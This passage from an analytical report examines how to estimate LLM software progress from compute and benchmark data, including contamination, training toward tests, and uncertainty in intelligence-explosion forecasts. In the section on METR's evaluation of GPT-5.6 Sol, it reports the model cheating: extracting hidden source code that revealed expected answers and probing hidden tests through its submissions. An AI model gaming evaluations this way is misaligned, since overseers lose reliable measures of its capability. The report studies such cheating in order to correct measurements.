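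DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a post-training process with no algorithmic innovation. It reused the steps from DeepSeek-V4, in the order of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and distillation in which a student model learns from a teacher's feedback on the student's answers. All the substantive changes were in the data, which came from automated systems for creating tasks and environments. DeepSeek built these systems itself, so it still spent money on the data even though it didn't buy it from a vendor.

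DeepSeek also increased the number of attempts the model made during reinforcement learning, so some of the improvement came from more compute. The company doesn't say how much. Its statement applies only to post-training, since the model's architecture changed a great deal. The statement is still good evidence that a developer can make progress in post-training without new algorithms.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes avoids the problem by putting expert data and distillation in one category and reinforcement learning in another, which he thinks can't really be measured as efficiency. He is right that these inputs differ from a better learning algorithm. But if a small model with reinforcement learning matches a larger one without it, the compute saving can be measured, as Epoch AI did for reasoning models. Purchased data can't be converted into compute this way,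 so a monitor can at most track spending on data alongside the software gain and check whether the two rise together.

### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each full generation of GPT. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke this pattern. Epoch AI thinks it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, and attributes this to OpenAI putting its effort into post-training a smaller model.

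Post-training was so small at first that scaling it up was cheap. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pre-training, and that new reasoning techniques let developers cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, the developer can get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training, which cuts the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate based on limited data.

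This doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the same techniques to GPT-4.5, or train the smaller model for longer. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Scaling up post-training requires collecting high-quality data and running many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI isn't sure how much that mattered.

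The saving applies only to the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also expected the exception to be temporary, with GPT-6 probably taking more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has described GPT-6 Astra as its largest training run, which fits that prediction.

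Epoch AI's account gives no range for GPT-5's reinforcement-learning compute. The closest published figure is the 1% to 30% assumed for the o-series. If OpenAI had scaled up reinforcement learning until it used as much compute as pre-training, GPT-5's total training compute would have doubled.

### Comparing GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

These three models show how much the estimated software gain depends on post-training. Comparing them requires a compute figure for each, and none of these figures comes from OpenAI.

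- **GPT-4:** Epoch AI estimates 2.1e25 FLOP from the hardware and the length of the run, rounded here to 2e25.
- **GPT-4.5:** Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, that gives 1.2e26 to 5.6e26 FLOP. The calculation below uses 2e26, ten times GPT-4's compute.
- **GPT-5:** 5e25 is an assumption. It's the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o, and it fits the observation that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 took less than three times its compute.

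The tenfold increase for GPT-4.5 has some support. tmychow uses the same figure for pre-training in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying the company was aiming for another 10x jump, though he may have meant effective compute. Epoch AI's list of large models gives a much lower figure, 6.4e25, but that was imputed from benchmark scores, so it can't be used to measure software progress.

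With the shortcut formula and k = 0.168, the results are:

| | GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1.60 to 2.09 | 1.60 to 2.65 |
| Growth of effective compute | 18x | 520x |
| Growth of training compute | 10x | 2.5x |
| Software gain | 1.8x | 210x |
| Time between releases | 2.0 years | 2.4 years |
| Software gain per year | 1.4x | 9x |

Reasoning explains most of the difference between the estimate that OpenAI's methods improved by 1.4x a year until February 2025 and the estimate that they then improved over 100-fold by August. It's very unlikely that the methods really improved so suddenly. GPT-4.5 was a large model without reasoning training, so it shows roughly what more pre-training achieved. GPT-5 combined a smaller model with reasoning techniques that OpenAI had been developing since before GPT-4.5 came out.

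Removing the gain from reasoning closes most of the gap. Epoch AI's central estimate of that gain is 10x, and removing it lowers GPT-5's software gain from 210x to 21x, or 3.5x a year. Removing only the half that comes from longer reasoning at inference leaves 5.7x a year. On the capability index, o3 gained about 80x over GPT-4o, and removing that much leaves 1.5x a year, almost the same as for GPT-4.5. But o3 may have had a better base model than GPT-4o, in which case 80x is too much to remove.

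Errors in estimated compute matter less for GPT-5. Adding 30% for reinforcement learning lowers the estimate of algorithmic progress from 9x to about 8x a year, and doubling GPT-5's compute lowers it to 7x. There is no public evidence that OpenAI used GPT-4.5 as a teacher, but if it did, adding all of GPT-4.5's compute would lower the estimate to 4.7x.

The GPT-4.5 estimate is more fragile because its software gain is close to 1x. It runs from 0.8x to 1.8x a year across the range implied by the hardware, and the lower end would mean OpenAI's methods had got worse. The slope changes both estimates but doesn't remove the gap between them. With the Llama 3.1 slope of 0.12, they are 2.5x and 26x a year, and with the Llama 2 slope of 0.20, they are 1.1x and 6x.

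The choice of benchmarks probably also disadvantages GPT-4.5. It had a reputation for good writing, which the index hardly measures, while maths and coding tests favour the kind of reasoning GPT-5 was trained for. A monitor comparing models from before and after the introduction of reasoning should therefore give separate estimates for models with and without it. Dividing the whole gain by the number of years turns what may be a one-off jump into a yearly rate, and extrapolating that rate would assume another jump of the same size every few years.

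## Correcting for contamination and training towards the test

Every estimate so far assumes that a gain in score reflects an equal gain in capability. But scores can rise faster than capability because of leaked questions, training on tasks that resemble the test, cheating during the test, or faulty questions and graders. A bias that adds the same amount to every model's index value cancels out in year-to-year comparisons, so only a bias that changes over time distorts the trend.

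| Source of bias | How it changes over time | Effect on the estimated software gain |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions | Grows as a benchmark ages and copies spread | Too high |
| Training on similar tasks | Has grown since about late 2023 | Too high, unless the skill carries over to other work |
| Cheating during the test | Probably growing, though the evidence is thin | Too high if cheating counts as success, too low if it counts as failure |
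| Faulty questions or graders | Roughly fixed, but matters more as scores approach the ceiling | Too low near the ceiling, or too high if newer models have memorised the expected answers |

### What a growing bias does to the estimate

If inflation adds d index units a year to the best score, the measured yearly rise is the true rise plus d. In the shortcut formula, this means that

measured software gain = true software gain × exp(d / k)

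With k = 0.168, inflation of 0.1 units a year multiplies the estimated gain by 1.8, so a true gain of 3.3x appears as about 6x. The table below corrects the shortcut's result of 5.3x a year for different values of d. The last row shows the correction for a bias against newer models.

| Inflation per year (index units) | In ECI points | Error factor | True gain if the measured gain is 5.3x |
|---|---|---|---|
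| 0.05 | 1.2 | 1.35x | 3.9x |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 1.8x | 2.9x |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 3.3x | 1.6x |
| −0.05 | −1.2 | 0.74x | 7.1x |

Inflation of 0.1 units in the index is less than a fifth of the yearly rise in the best score. In the middle of the range, it corresponds to about 12 percentage points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and 5 on one as shallow as WeirdML. If leaked questions inflate only one of ten equally weighted benchmarks by this much, the index rises by roughly a tenth as much.

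### Leaked questions

Test questions can enter the training data as exact copies or by less obvious routes. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether AI agents take illegitimate shortcuts, reviews several of the latter. Paraphrased questions get past filters that look for matching text, and developers may train on datasets derived from a benchmark.

Developers can check their training data for overlap with benchmarks, but outsiders can't do this for a closed model. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with similar meaning.

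Researchers can look for signs of contamination in the scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares two mathematics tests, MATH-500 and AIME 2025. All the models came out after MATH-500, so any of them could have been trained on its questions. Only those released after 6 February 2025 could have been trained on the AIME 2025 questions. If those questions had leaked into the training data, the later models should do better on AIME 2025 than their MATH-500 scores predict.

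Among 90 models with overlapping MATH-500 scores, the later ones did slightly better than predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Zhang and colleagues find no clear sign of inflation, though they can't rule out a modest effect. The test also can't detect anything that raises both scores, such as heavy training on competition mathematics.

### Training on the test task

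A developer can prepare a model for a benchmark without training it on any of the benchmark's questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and trains on the closest ones. Even the top-ranked documents had a similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match, so a search for leaked questions would not flag such a training set.

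In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) measured how much this kind of preparation matters. They tested 56 open base models (models without post-training) on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. At equal pre-training compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The calculations in earlier sections would count that lead as a software gain.

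The researchers then gave every model the same fine-tuning, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before retesting on MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples before retesting on GSM8K. Older models improved greatly, some from the level of random guessing, while newer ones improved little. The remaining difference between older and newer models was small and not statistically significant.

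They also plotted the best score at each level of compute. After the preparation, the area that newer models added under that frontier shrank to a sixth of its size. If the log of a 5.3x yearly gain shrank by the same proportion, the gain would fall to 1.3x. This illustration is extreme because it applies a result from two benchmarks and older base models to an index of many benchmarks.

One objection is that better training data is part of software progress. Fine-tuning an old model on 600,000 mathematics examples gives it some of the improvements that developers of newer models made, so the comparison may remove real progress along with the bias. The improvement should count as real progress to the extent that it carries over to tasks that look different.

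Newer models' lead on MMLU disappeared when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared how likely a model found each possible answer, instead of listing the options and asking it to choose. The newer models had become better at multiple-choice questions without necessarily knowing more. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and ARC Challenge, a set of school-level questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, newer models had no significant lead in the original format but a large one when the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice. Leaked answers would not explain this pattern, so the researchers think training on the task probably matters more than contamination.

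Task training can also distort the compute slope. The open Pythia models scored no better than chance on both benchmarks at every size, which would imply that more compute does not improve performance. After the same task training as the other models, they improved with compute much as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 did. A monitor who estimates the compute slope k from models unfamiliar with the test format can get a value that is far too low.

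Newer models show a similar effect. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compares versions of Qwen2.5-Math that various teams had fine-tuned for reasoning with their base models. At 7 billion parameters, the larger of two sizes, the fine-tuned versions led by an average of 27 percentage points in the published results. Wang and Heckel then briefly trained every model with reinforcement learning, first on one question with its answer, then on the benchmark's questions without answers, using the model's most common response as the target. After this training, the average lead almost vanished.

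To check whether the models were just learning the test, the researchers trained them on half the questions of one benchmark and tested them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's outputs, kept a consistent lead, so at least some of the gain from fine-tuning came from more than familiarity with the test. The study covers small open models, and the training it used was reinforcement learning, which can make a model more useful in practice.

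Zhang and colleagues' main analysis, of several thousand open models, also suggests that progress differs by subject. For each level of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed. That score stayed fairly stable from one period to the next on four of six benchmarks, but kept rising on MATH Level 5. Epoch AI advises caution in interpreting results on this benchmark, because many models have been fine-tuned on mathematics that may overlap with it. Some of the rise is probably real, since reinforcement learning works well for mathematics. Contamination could also hide progress, because a few contaminated early models would inflate the estimated score for their period and make later improvement look smaller.

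### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software problems from 12 public Python projects. A model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI published this set in 2024, after experts screened out faulty problems from an earlier version. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

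OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were missing from the description. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

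These percentages apply to problems that o3 found difficult, so they don't mean that 59.4% of the benchmark is faulty. The 82 problems are about 16% of the full set. If none of them were solvable without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%, only 3 points above the best model's 80.9%.

The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. With a ceiling of 84% instead of 100%, that rise is about three and a half times as large in log-odds, so ignoring the faults would understate the rate of progress. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the whole six-month rise. If models increasingly pass such problems from memory, the trend overstates the rate of progress.

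OpenAI found direct evidence that models had memorized some of the problems. It used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem over 15 turns. All three reproduced parts of some original fixes or problem descriptions. In one case, Gemini reproduced both when given little more than the problem's identification number.

The audit doesn't report how much contamination inflated scores or what share of the problems each model could recall. It also didn't test older models in the same way, so it can't show how the effect grew. Contamination also can't be cleanly separated from useful knowledge. GPT-5.2 got past one faulty test by recalling the release notes of Django, a popular web framework, which a good programmer might also know.

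Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed". It also reports a significant upgrade in February 2026 to the software that connects models to the benchmark, and this upgrade may have caused a jump in Epoch's own scores.

### Cheating and the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

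METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures. It also calculated the horizon with those attempts discarded and with them counted as successes. The last two columns below show the results converted with the formulas from earlier sections, using k = 0.168.

| Treatment of cheating | Horizon | 95% interval | Implied index value | Effective compute, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
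| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 3.0 | 1x |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 3.5 | 19x |
| Success | over 270 hours | not given | over 3.9 | over 160x |

Over one year, choosing the second row instead of the first would multiply the estimated software gain by 19. These factors are only illustrations, because all three horizons are beyond the range in which Ho and colleagues fitted the conversion. GPT-5, the most capable model in their table of notable models, has an index value of 2.65. Two of the horizons are also far above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements.

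METR handled cheating in three ways and does not consider any of the resulting figures robust. Counting cheating as failure penalises a model that could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success gives credit for an exploit. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, released months earlier.

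METR still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities. That judgment is reasonable for assessing risk, but a monitor can't use it as new evidence about the trend because it was partly based on the trend. Monitors should also find out whether anyone checked for cheating on the other benchmarks in their index, since successful cheats are otherwise scored as real successes.

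### Checks an outsider can make

**Newly written tests.** A model can't have memorised questions that people wrote after its release, but it may have trained on many similar ones. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) found this problem in models that forecast series of numbers, such as temperatures or exchange rates. All the test data came from after every model's release, yet pre-trained models still had their largest advantage on Wikipedia page views, where the best of them made errors 28% smaller than those of the best classical method. Page views made up most of the training data for one model family, TimesFM, whose lead over a rival family was much larger on page views than on other data. The same problem could also affect language models on a new mathematics exam in a familiar style. Unusual tasks, such as those in WeirdML V2, reduce it.

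A monitor can change the numbers, wording or format of old questions and see how far scores fall. The changes may also make the questions harder, so older models need to take both versions for comparison. Suppose an old model loses 2 percentage points and a model released a year later loses 8. If the benchmark is as steep as ARC-AGI, both scores are near 50% and the rest of the index is equally inflated, the extra 6 points suggest that the newer model's index score is inflated by about 0.05 units. The measured software gain would then be too high by a factor of about 1.3. This check misses training on the general type of task, because a model trained that way also does well on the altered questions.

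**Private test sets.** Keeping the questions secret prevents ordinary leaks, so OpenAI recommends privately written tests. Epoch AI also blocks bots from accessing its records of test runs and, for FrontierMath, shows only the records for ten public questions. However, testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers. A developer can also fit a model to a private test without seeing any questions, by repeatedly submitting new versions and keeping the highest-scoring one. Secrecy doesn't prevent training on similar tasks or cheating either, and it makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty questions.

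**Retesting old models on new benchmarks** compares them with new models on questions that neither could have memorised, provided the questions are newer than both. But new benchmarks tend to require skills that developers of newer models train for, such as using tools, working through long tasks or following the strict answer formats that lowered older models' scores on GPQA Diamond. In Wang and Heckel's study, base models did much better on a test of clinical decisions after practising the task.

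This handicap widens the gap between old and new models and makes the software gain look larger. Leaked questions on old benchmarks have the same effect, so the true gain may lie below both estimates instead of between them. Including a few solved examples in the prompt helps, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did that in their original tests and still found leads of 7 and 19 points. Fine-tuning every model is more thorough but requires access that developers of closed models may not give. Its results also depend on the training data. Wang and Heckel found that one model's accuracy on MATH-500 varied by over 16 percentage points with the choice of fine-tuning dataset.

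## Combining the errors and stating a result

With the average Llama slope, the shortcut formula gave a software gain of 5.3x a year. This table shows how that result changes when one input varies and the others stay at their central values: a yearly rise in capability (C) of 0.55 units, a compute slope (k) of 0.168, and 5x growth in training compute.

| Input | Values tried | Software gain per year |
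|---|---|---|
| Yearly rise in C | 0.45 to 0.67 | 2.9x to 11x |
| Compute slope k | 0.20 to 0.12 | 3.1x to 20x |
| Growth of training compute | 10x to 2x | 2.6x to 13x |

The values for the rise in C are the 95% interval from Ho and colleagues, and those for k are the slopes of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Epoch AI's interval for compute growth, 4x to 6x, would give a much narrower result of 4.4x to 6.6x, but it describes average growth since 2020. There are hardly any good compute estimates for the past year, so a range of 2x to 10x better reflects the uncertainty for that period.

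Uncertainty in k widens the range of estimates more when capability rises faster. At 0.55 units a year, the highest and lowest slopes give software gains that differ by a factor of 6. At twice that pace, they give 49x and 1,900x, a factor of 39. The method is therefore least precise when progress is fastest, which is when a monitor most needs a good estimate.

If all three inputs were wrong in the same direction, the software gain could be anywhere from 0.9x to 130x a year. That's unlikely if the errors are independent. The usual way to combine independent errors is to express each as a logarithmic distance from the central estimate, square the distances, add them and take the square root. Doing this separately for the upward and downward errors gives a range of 1.8x to 30x.

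The range for k is only the spread between three families of open models, so the overall range is not a true confidence interval. It also does not account for inflated scores, reinforcement-learning compute or longer reasoning at inference, all of which tend to make the estimate too high. The top of the overall range is therefore less plausible than the arithmetic implies.

### Longer windows

A monitor who compares only two models needs a compute estimate for each. If both estimates could be off by a factor F, and the errors are independent, then

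yearly uncertainty factor = F^(√2 ÷ years between the models)

The √2 is there because independent errors at the two ends partly offset each other. Here are the results for the three confidence grades that Epoch AI gives its compute estimates:

| Grade of both estimates | 1 year apart | 2.5 years apart | 5 years apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (3x) | 4.7x | 1.9x | 1.4x |
| Likely (10x) | 26x | 3.7x | 1.9x |
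| Speculative (31x) | 130x | 7x | 2.6x |

Suppose two closed models came out a year apart, both have "Likely" estimates, and the calculated software gain is 5.3x. The true gain could be from 0.2x to about 140x. To estimate the yearly gain to within a factor of 2, the models would have to be 4.7 years apart, or 2.2 years apart if both had "Confident" estimates.

Adding models between the two ends reduces the uncertainty less than one might expect. With ten evenly spaced models, all graded "Likely", the uncertainty over one year falls from 26x to about 10x, and the uncertainty over 2.5 years from 3.7x to 2.5x.

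Capability scores have errors too. Claude Fable 5's index value, for example, could be off by 3 ECI points, or about 0.125 units on the scale used here. If the scores at the start and end of the period both have errors of that size, the annual software gain is uncertain by a factor of 2.9 when measured over one year and 1.5 when measured over 2.5 years.

A long window hides changes of pace by averaging over them. A 4.7-year window ending in late 2026 would start before GPT-4 and include both the slower period before April 2024 and the faster one after it. It makes sense to use the long window for the main estimate and to give the most recent year separately, with its much wider range.

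### Biases that cancel and biases that don't

Errors that affect every model equally, such as a wrong assumption about utilisation or a constant added to every index value, do not change the growth rate. Multiplying every index value by the same factor does not change it either, provided that the yearly rise and k come from the same edition of the index, because both are then multiplied by that factor.

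An error at only one end of the window doesn't cancel. Such an error can easily occur when the older model is open and the newer one is closed. If outsiders underestimate the closed model's compute by a factor of three, the estimated software gain over the window will be three times too high. Over 2.5 years, that's an error of about 1.6x a year.

Lengthening the window doesn't reduce an error in k. If the right slope for closed models is 0.20, the true gain is 3.1x a year instead of 5.3x, whether the data cover one year or ten. The same goes for biases that build up steadily, such as scores that become slightly more inflated every year. Better compute estimates and longer windows can therefore make a result look precise when it's still wrong by a factor of 2 or more.

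### What to report

A reader can't interpret "5x a year" without knowing what it measures and which assumptions went into it. The example column below fills in the template for the calculation in this section.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Frontier or catch-up progress, as a yearly factor | Frontier progress, about 5x a year |
| Window | Dates for each input | Capability from 2023 to 2025, compute since 2020 |
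| Measure | Index, edition and reasoning settings | Ho and colleagues' index of December 2025, with each model's best available result |
| Compute | Average or individual estimates, and which training they cover | Average growth of 5x a year, mainly pre-training |
| Slope | k and the models it comes from | 0.168, from twelve open Llama models |
| Range | Which inputs varied, and how they were combined | 2x to 30x, varying the rise in C, k and compute growth |
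| Omissions | Known biases left uncorrected, with their direction | Inflated scores and inference compute, both of which make the estimate too high |

Filling in the template shows that the example's capability and compute trends cover different periods, which is a weakness. Writing "about 5x" is also better than writing "5.3x", because the decimal place means nothing when the range is 2x to 30x.

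Some problems are visible in a published estimate before anyone redoes the work:

| Warning sign | Check |
|---|---|
| The compute of some models may come from their benchmark scores | Look up how the database estimated them, remove the imputed ones and recalculate |
| The trend has very few models or covers less than two years | Remove the first model, then the last, and see how far the result moves |
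| k comes from all models pooled together | Fit it within families and compare |
| k and the yearly rise come from different editions of an index | Recalculate both on one edition |
| The compute figures leave out reinforcement learning | Assume that it makes up 1% and then 50% of the newest model's training compute |
| Most of the rise comes from maths and coding | Rebuild the index without each subject in turn |
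| The range reflects only the statistical error of one fit | Vary k and compute growth as well |
| The gain is below 1x or in the hundreds | Calculate the k that would give an ordinary result, and judge whether it's plausible |
| Several estimates agree closely | Trace each to its data and see which inputs they share |

For example, when Anthropic's capability index rose at 1.9 times its earlier pace, the shortcut formula gave a software gain of about 100x a year. For the gain to be 5.3x instead, k would have to be 0.32, nearly twice the Llama average. That is a large difference, but newer models may benefit more from compute, so a monitor that reports the 100x should also say that k may be higher.

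### Tracing the 4.5-month doubling

Tracing an estimate to its source is especially worthwhile when other people build on it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen if AI systems did all the work of AI research. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculate that the pace of progress could increase tenfold within about 1.5 years if research remains as productive as their central estimates suggest and nothing else slows progress.

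The calculation starts with software whose quality doubles in 4.5 months. Better software then speeds up the research, so each doubling takes only 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. The total time is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

Chan and colleagues cite the Rosetta Stone paper by Ho and colleagues for the 4.5-month figure. That paper's central estimate of about 6x a year is a doubling roughly every 4.6 months. The 4.5-month figure therefore depends on the same twelve Llama models as the 5.3x in this section, so the two can't confirm each other.

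The 17 months is proportional to the length of the first doubling, so the uncertainty in the software gain carries over directly:

| Software gain per year | First doubling | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 12 months | 46 months |
| 4x (Llama 2 slope) | 6 months | 23 months |
| 6x (central estimate) | 4.6 months | 18 months |
| 20x (Llama 3.1 slope) | 2.8 months | 11 months |
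| 30x | 2.4 months | 9 months |

The 1.5 years could thus be anything from nine months to nearly four years, even if every other assumption is right, and those assumptions are also uncertain. The 76% comes from estimates of how strongly research responds to effort, and some of those estimates have 90% intervals that include values at which progress would slow down. Chan and colleagues point out that the estimates may be too high because they come from a period when compute was growing quickly, and some software gains need growing compute. They also assume that the effective number of automated researchers grows in proportion to training efficiency, which they call potentially questionable.

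### How Tadepalli's result depends on the rate

In Tadepalli's model, AI research can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips and staff only if AI systems quickly take over new research tasks and become more efficient at the tasks they already do. Their efficiency must grow faster than research effort has been growing, because new ideas get harder to find.

The central estimates are only just above that threshold. Tadepalli puts efficiency growth at 2.5x a year and the growth of research staff at leading companies at 2.4x. The ratio of their logarithms is 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, and progress can keep accelerating only if this ratio exceeds 1. The corresponding ratio for taking over new tasks is 3.45, well above 1.

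Small differences in efficiency growth can therefore change the outcome. Tadepalli calculates that learning its true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration happens. Learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%, and the remaining 31% depends on how efficiency combines with them. These percentages describe the model's simulations, which leave out the need for compute to run experiments. That need could stop an acceleration by itself.

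The 2.5x is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to Gundlach and colleagues' price data, which give 3.2x a year. The rest is split evenly among the 2024 study of language models (2.7x), a similar study of image recognition (2.5x) and the part of past progress that doesn't depend on scale (1.1x).

Tadepalli's 95% interval for the average, 1.5x to 7.5x, excludes one of the four estimates, 1.1x. This can happen because Tadepalli averages the four error margins without adding the disagreement between the sources. Including that disagreement would widen the interval and probably raise efficiency's share of the uncertainty above 45%.

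The frontier trend also can't establish whether efficiency gains exceed the threshold for runaway acceleration. Tadepalli's model uses the gain in running AI systems, which Gundlach and colleagues assume is roughly the square root of the gain in training. Taking square roots turns the central estimate of 5.3x into 2.3x, just below the threshold of 2.4x. The range of 1.8x to 30x becomes 1.4x to 5.5x, which extends well to either side of the threshold. Tadepalli suggests that a policymaker could prevent a runaway acceleration by capping efficiency growth, which at the central estimates would mean lowering the ratio by about 6%. Outsiders couldn't check compliance, because the error in their estimates is many times larger than 6%.

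### Which disclosures would help most

The sensitivity table also shows what a monitor would gain from knowing each input exactly:

| What the monitor learns | Range for the software gain |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1.8x to 30x |
| Growth of training compute | 2.4x to 23x |
| k for the closed models | 2.1x to 17x |
| Both | 2.9x to 11x |

Training compute should still come first, even though learning k would narrow this range more, because calculating k for a family of models requires knowing how much compute each one took. Errors in compute are also by far the largest source of uncertainty for a single developer over a single year. If the developer stated the compute of two models to within 1.5x, the yearly uncertainty from compute would fall from 26x to 1.8x.

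A developer could provide most of this without revealing how much compute it used. The formula uses only the growth in compute, so the developer would only have to publish the ratio of a new model's training compute to its predecessor's and define clearly what counts as training compute.

**A family of models trained with the same recipe** comes second. The developer would train several sizes with the same data and methods, without distillation, and publish their scores and relative compute. The sizes should be far apart. If each score could be off by 3 ECI points, uncertainty in k alone would leave a range of about 2.9x to 14x with two models 100x apart in compute, hardly better than the Llama slopes, and about 3.4x to 9.5x with models 1,000x apart. Even the 100x comparison would be useful, because it would show whether slopes from open models apply to closed ones at all.

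**Post-training compute** comes third. If reinforcement learning makes up no more than half of training compute, leaving it out at most doubles the estimated gain, which is a smaller error than the others can cause.

Companies may be more willing to share such figures in confidence. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to give them and outside auditors standardised reports that cover, among other things, improvements in algorithmic efficiency. They also want to know how companies divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems. That breakdown would help estimate how strongly progress responds to effort, which can't be worked out from the software gain alone, even if it is measured perfectly.

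### What developers conclude when they know the compute

Developers know their own training compute and can train families of models to measure k. That removes much of the error described above, but someone still has to judge what caused a gain. Anthropic's 2026 system cards, which are safety reports on its new models, illustrate this.

In its April card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic tracks capability with its own version of the index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the card, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable to public ones. To check for acceleration, Anthropic splits the trend at an earlier model, fits a line to each part and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

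On Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index, the later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on where the trend was split. Even a company with complete records of its own compute therefore got a range of more than 2x for the acceleration alone. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain. If an outsider put 4.3 into the shortcut formula, with an earlier pace of 0.55 units a year, the software gain would be about 260,000x a year.

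Much of the bend came from a single model. Anthropic put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the line through its earlier models. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model released later, was only about 1 point above the line.

Anthropic interviewed the people involved rather than calculating how much of the gain came from AI systems helping with research. It concluded that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance", as quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*. Interviews are a reasonable way to find out who had an important idea, but they are less suited to adding up many small time savings, such as when an AI system writes the code for hundreds of experiments.

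In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 didn't cross its threshold for a dramatic acceleration attributable to AI, and wasn't close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers. METR's investigators later attributed most of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress as of October to its use of AI. Both could be right, since the assessments are months apart and a large contribution from AI can still fall short of Anthropic's threshold. But Anthropic both set that threshold and decides whether its models have crossed it, which is a good reason for outsiders to repeat the assessment.

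Anthropic has also measured automation more directly. Its staff sorted the company's model development work into 378 categories, weighted each by the time people spend on it, and rated how far AI has automated it. However, Tadepalli couldn't use these ratings to estimate how quickly AI is automating research, because Anthropic published only the totals. Ratings for each category would let outsiders check whether the work AI has automated is the work that produced the gains.
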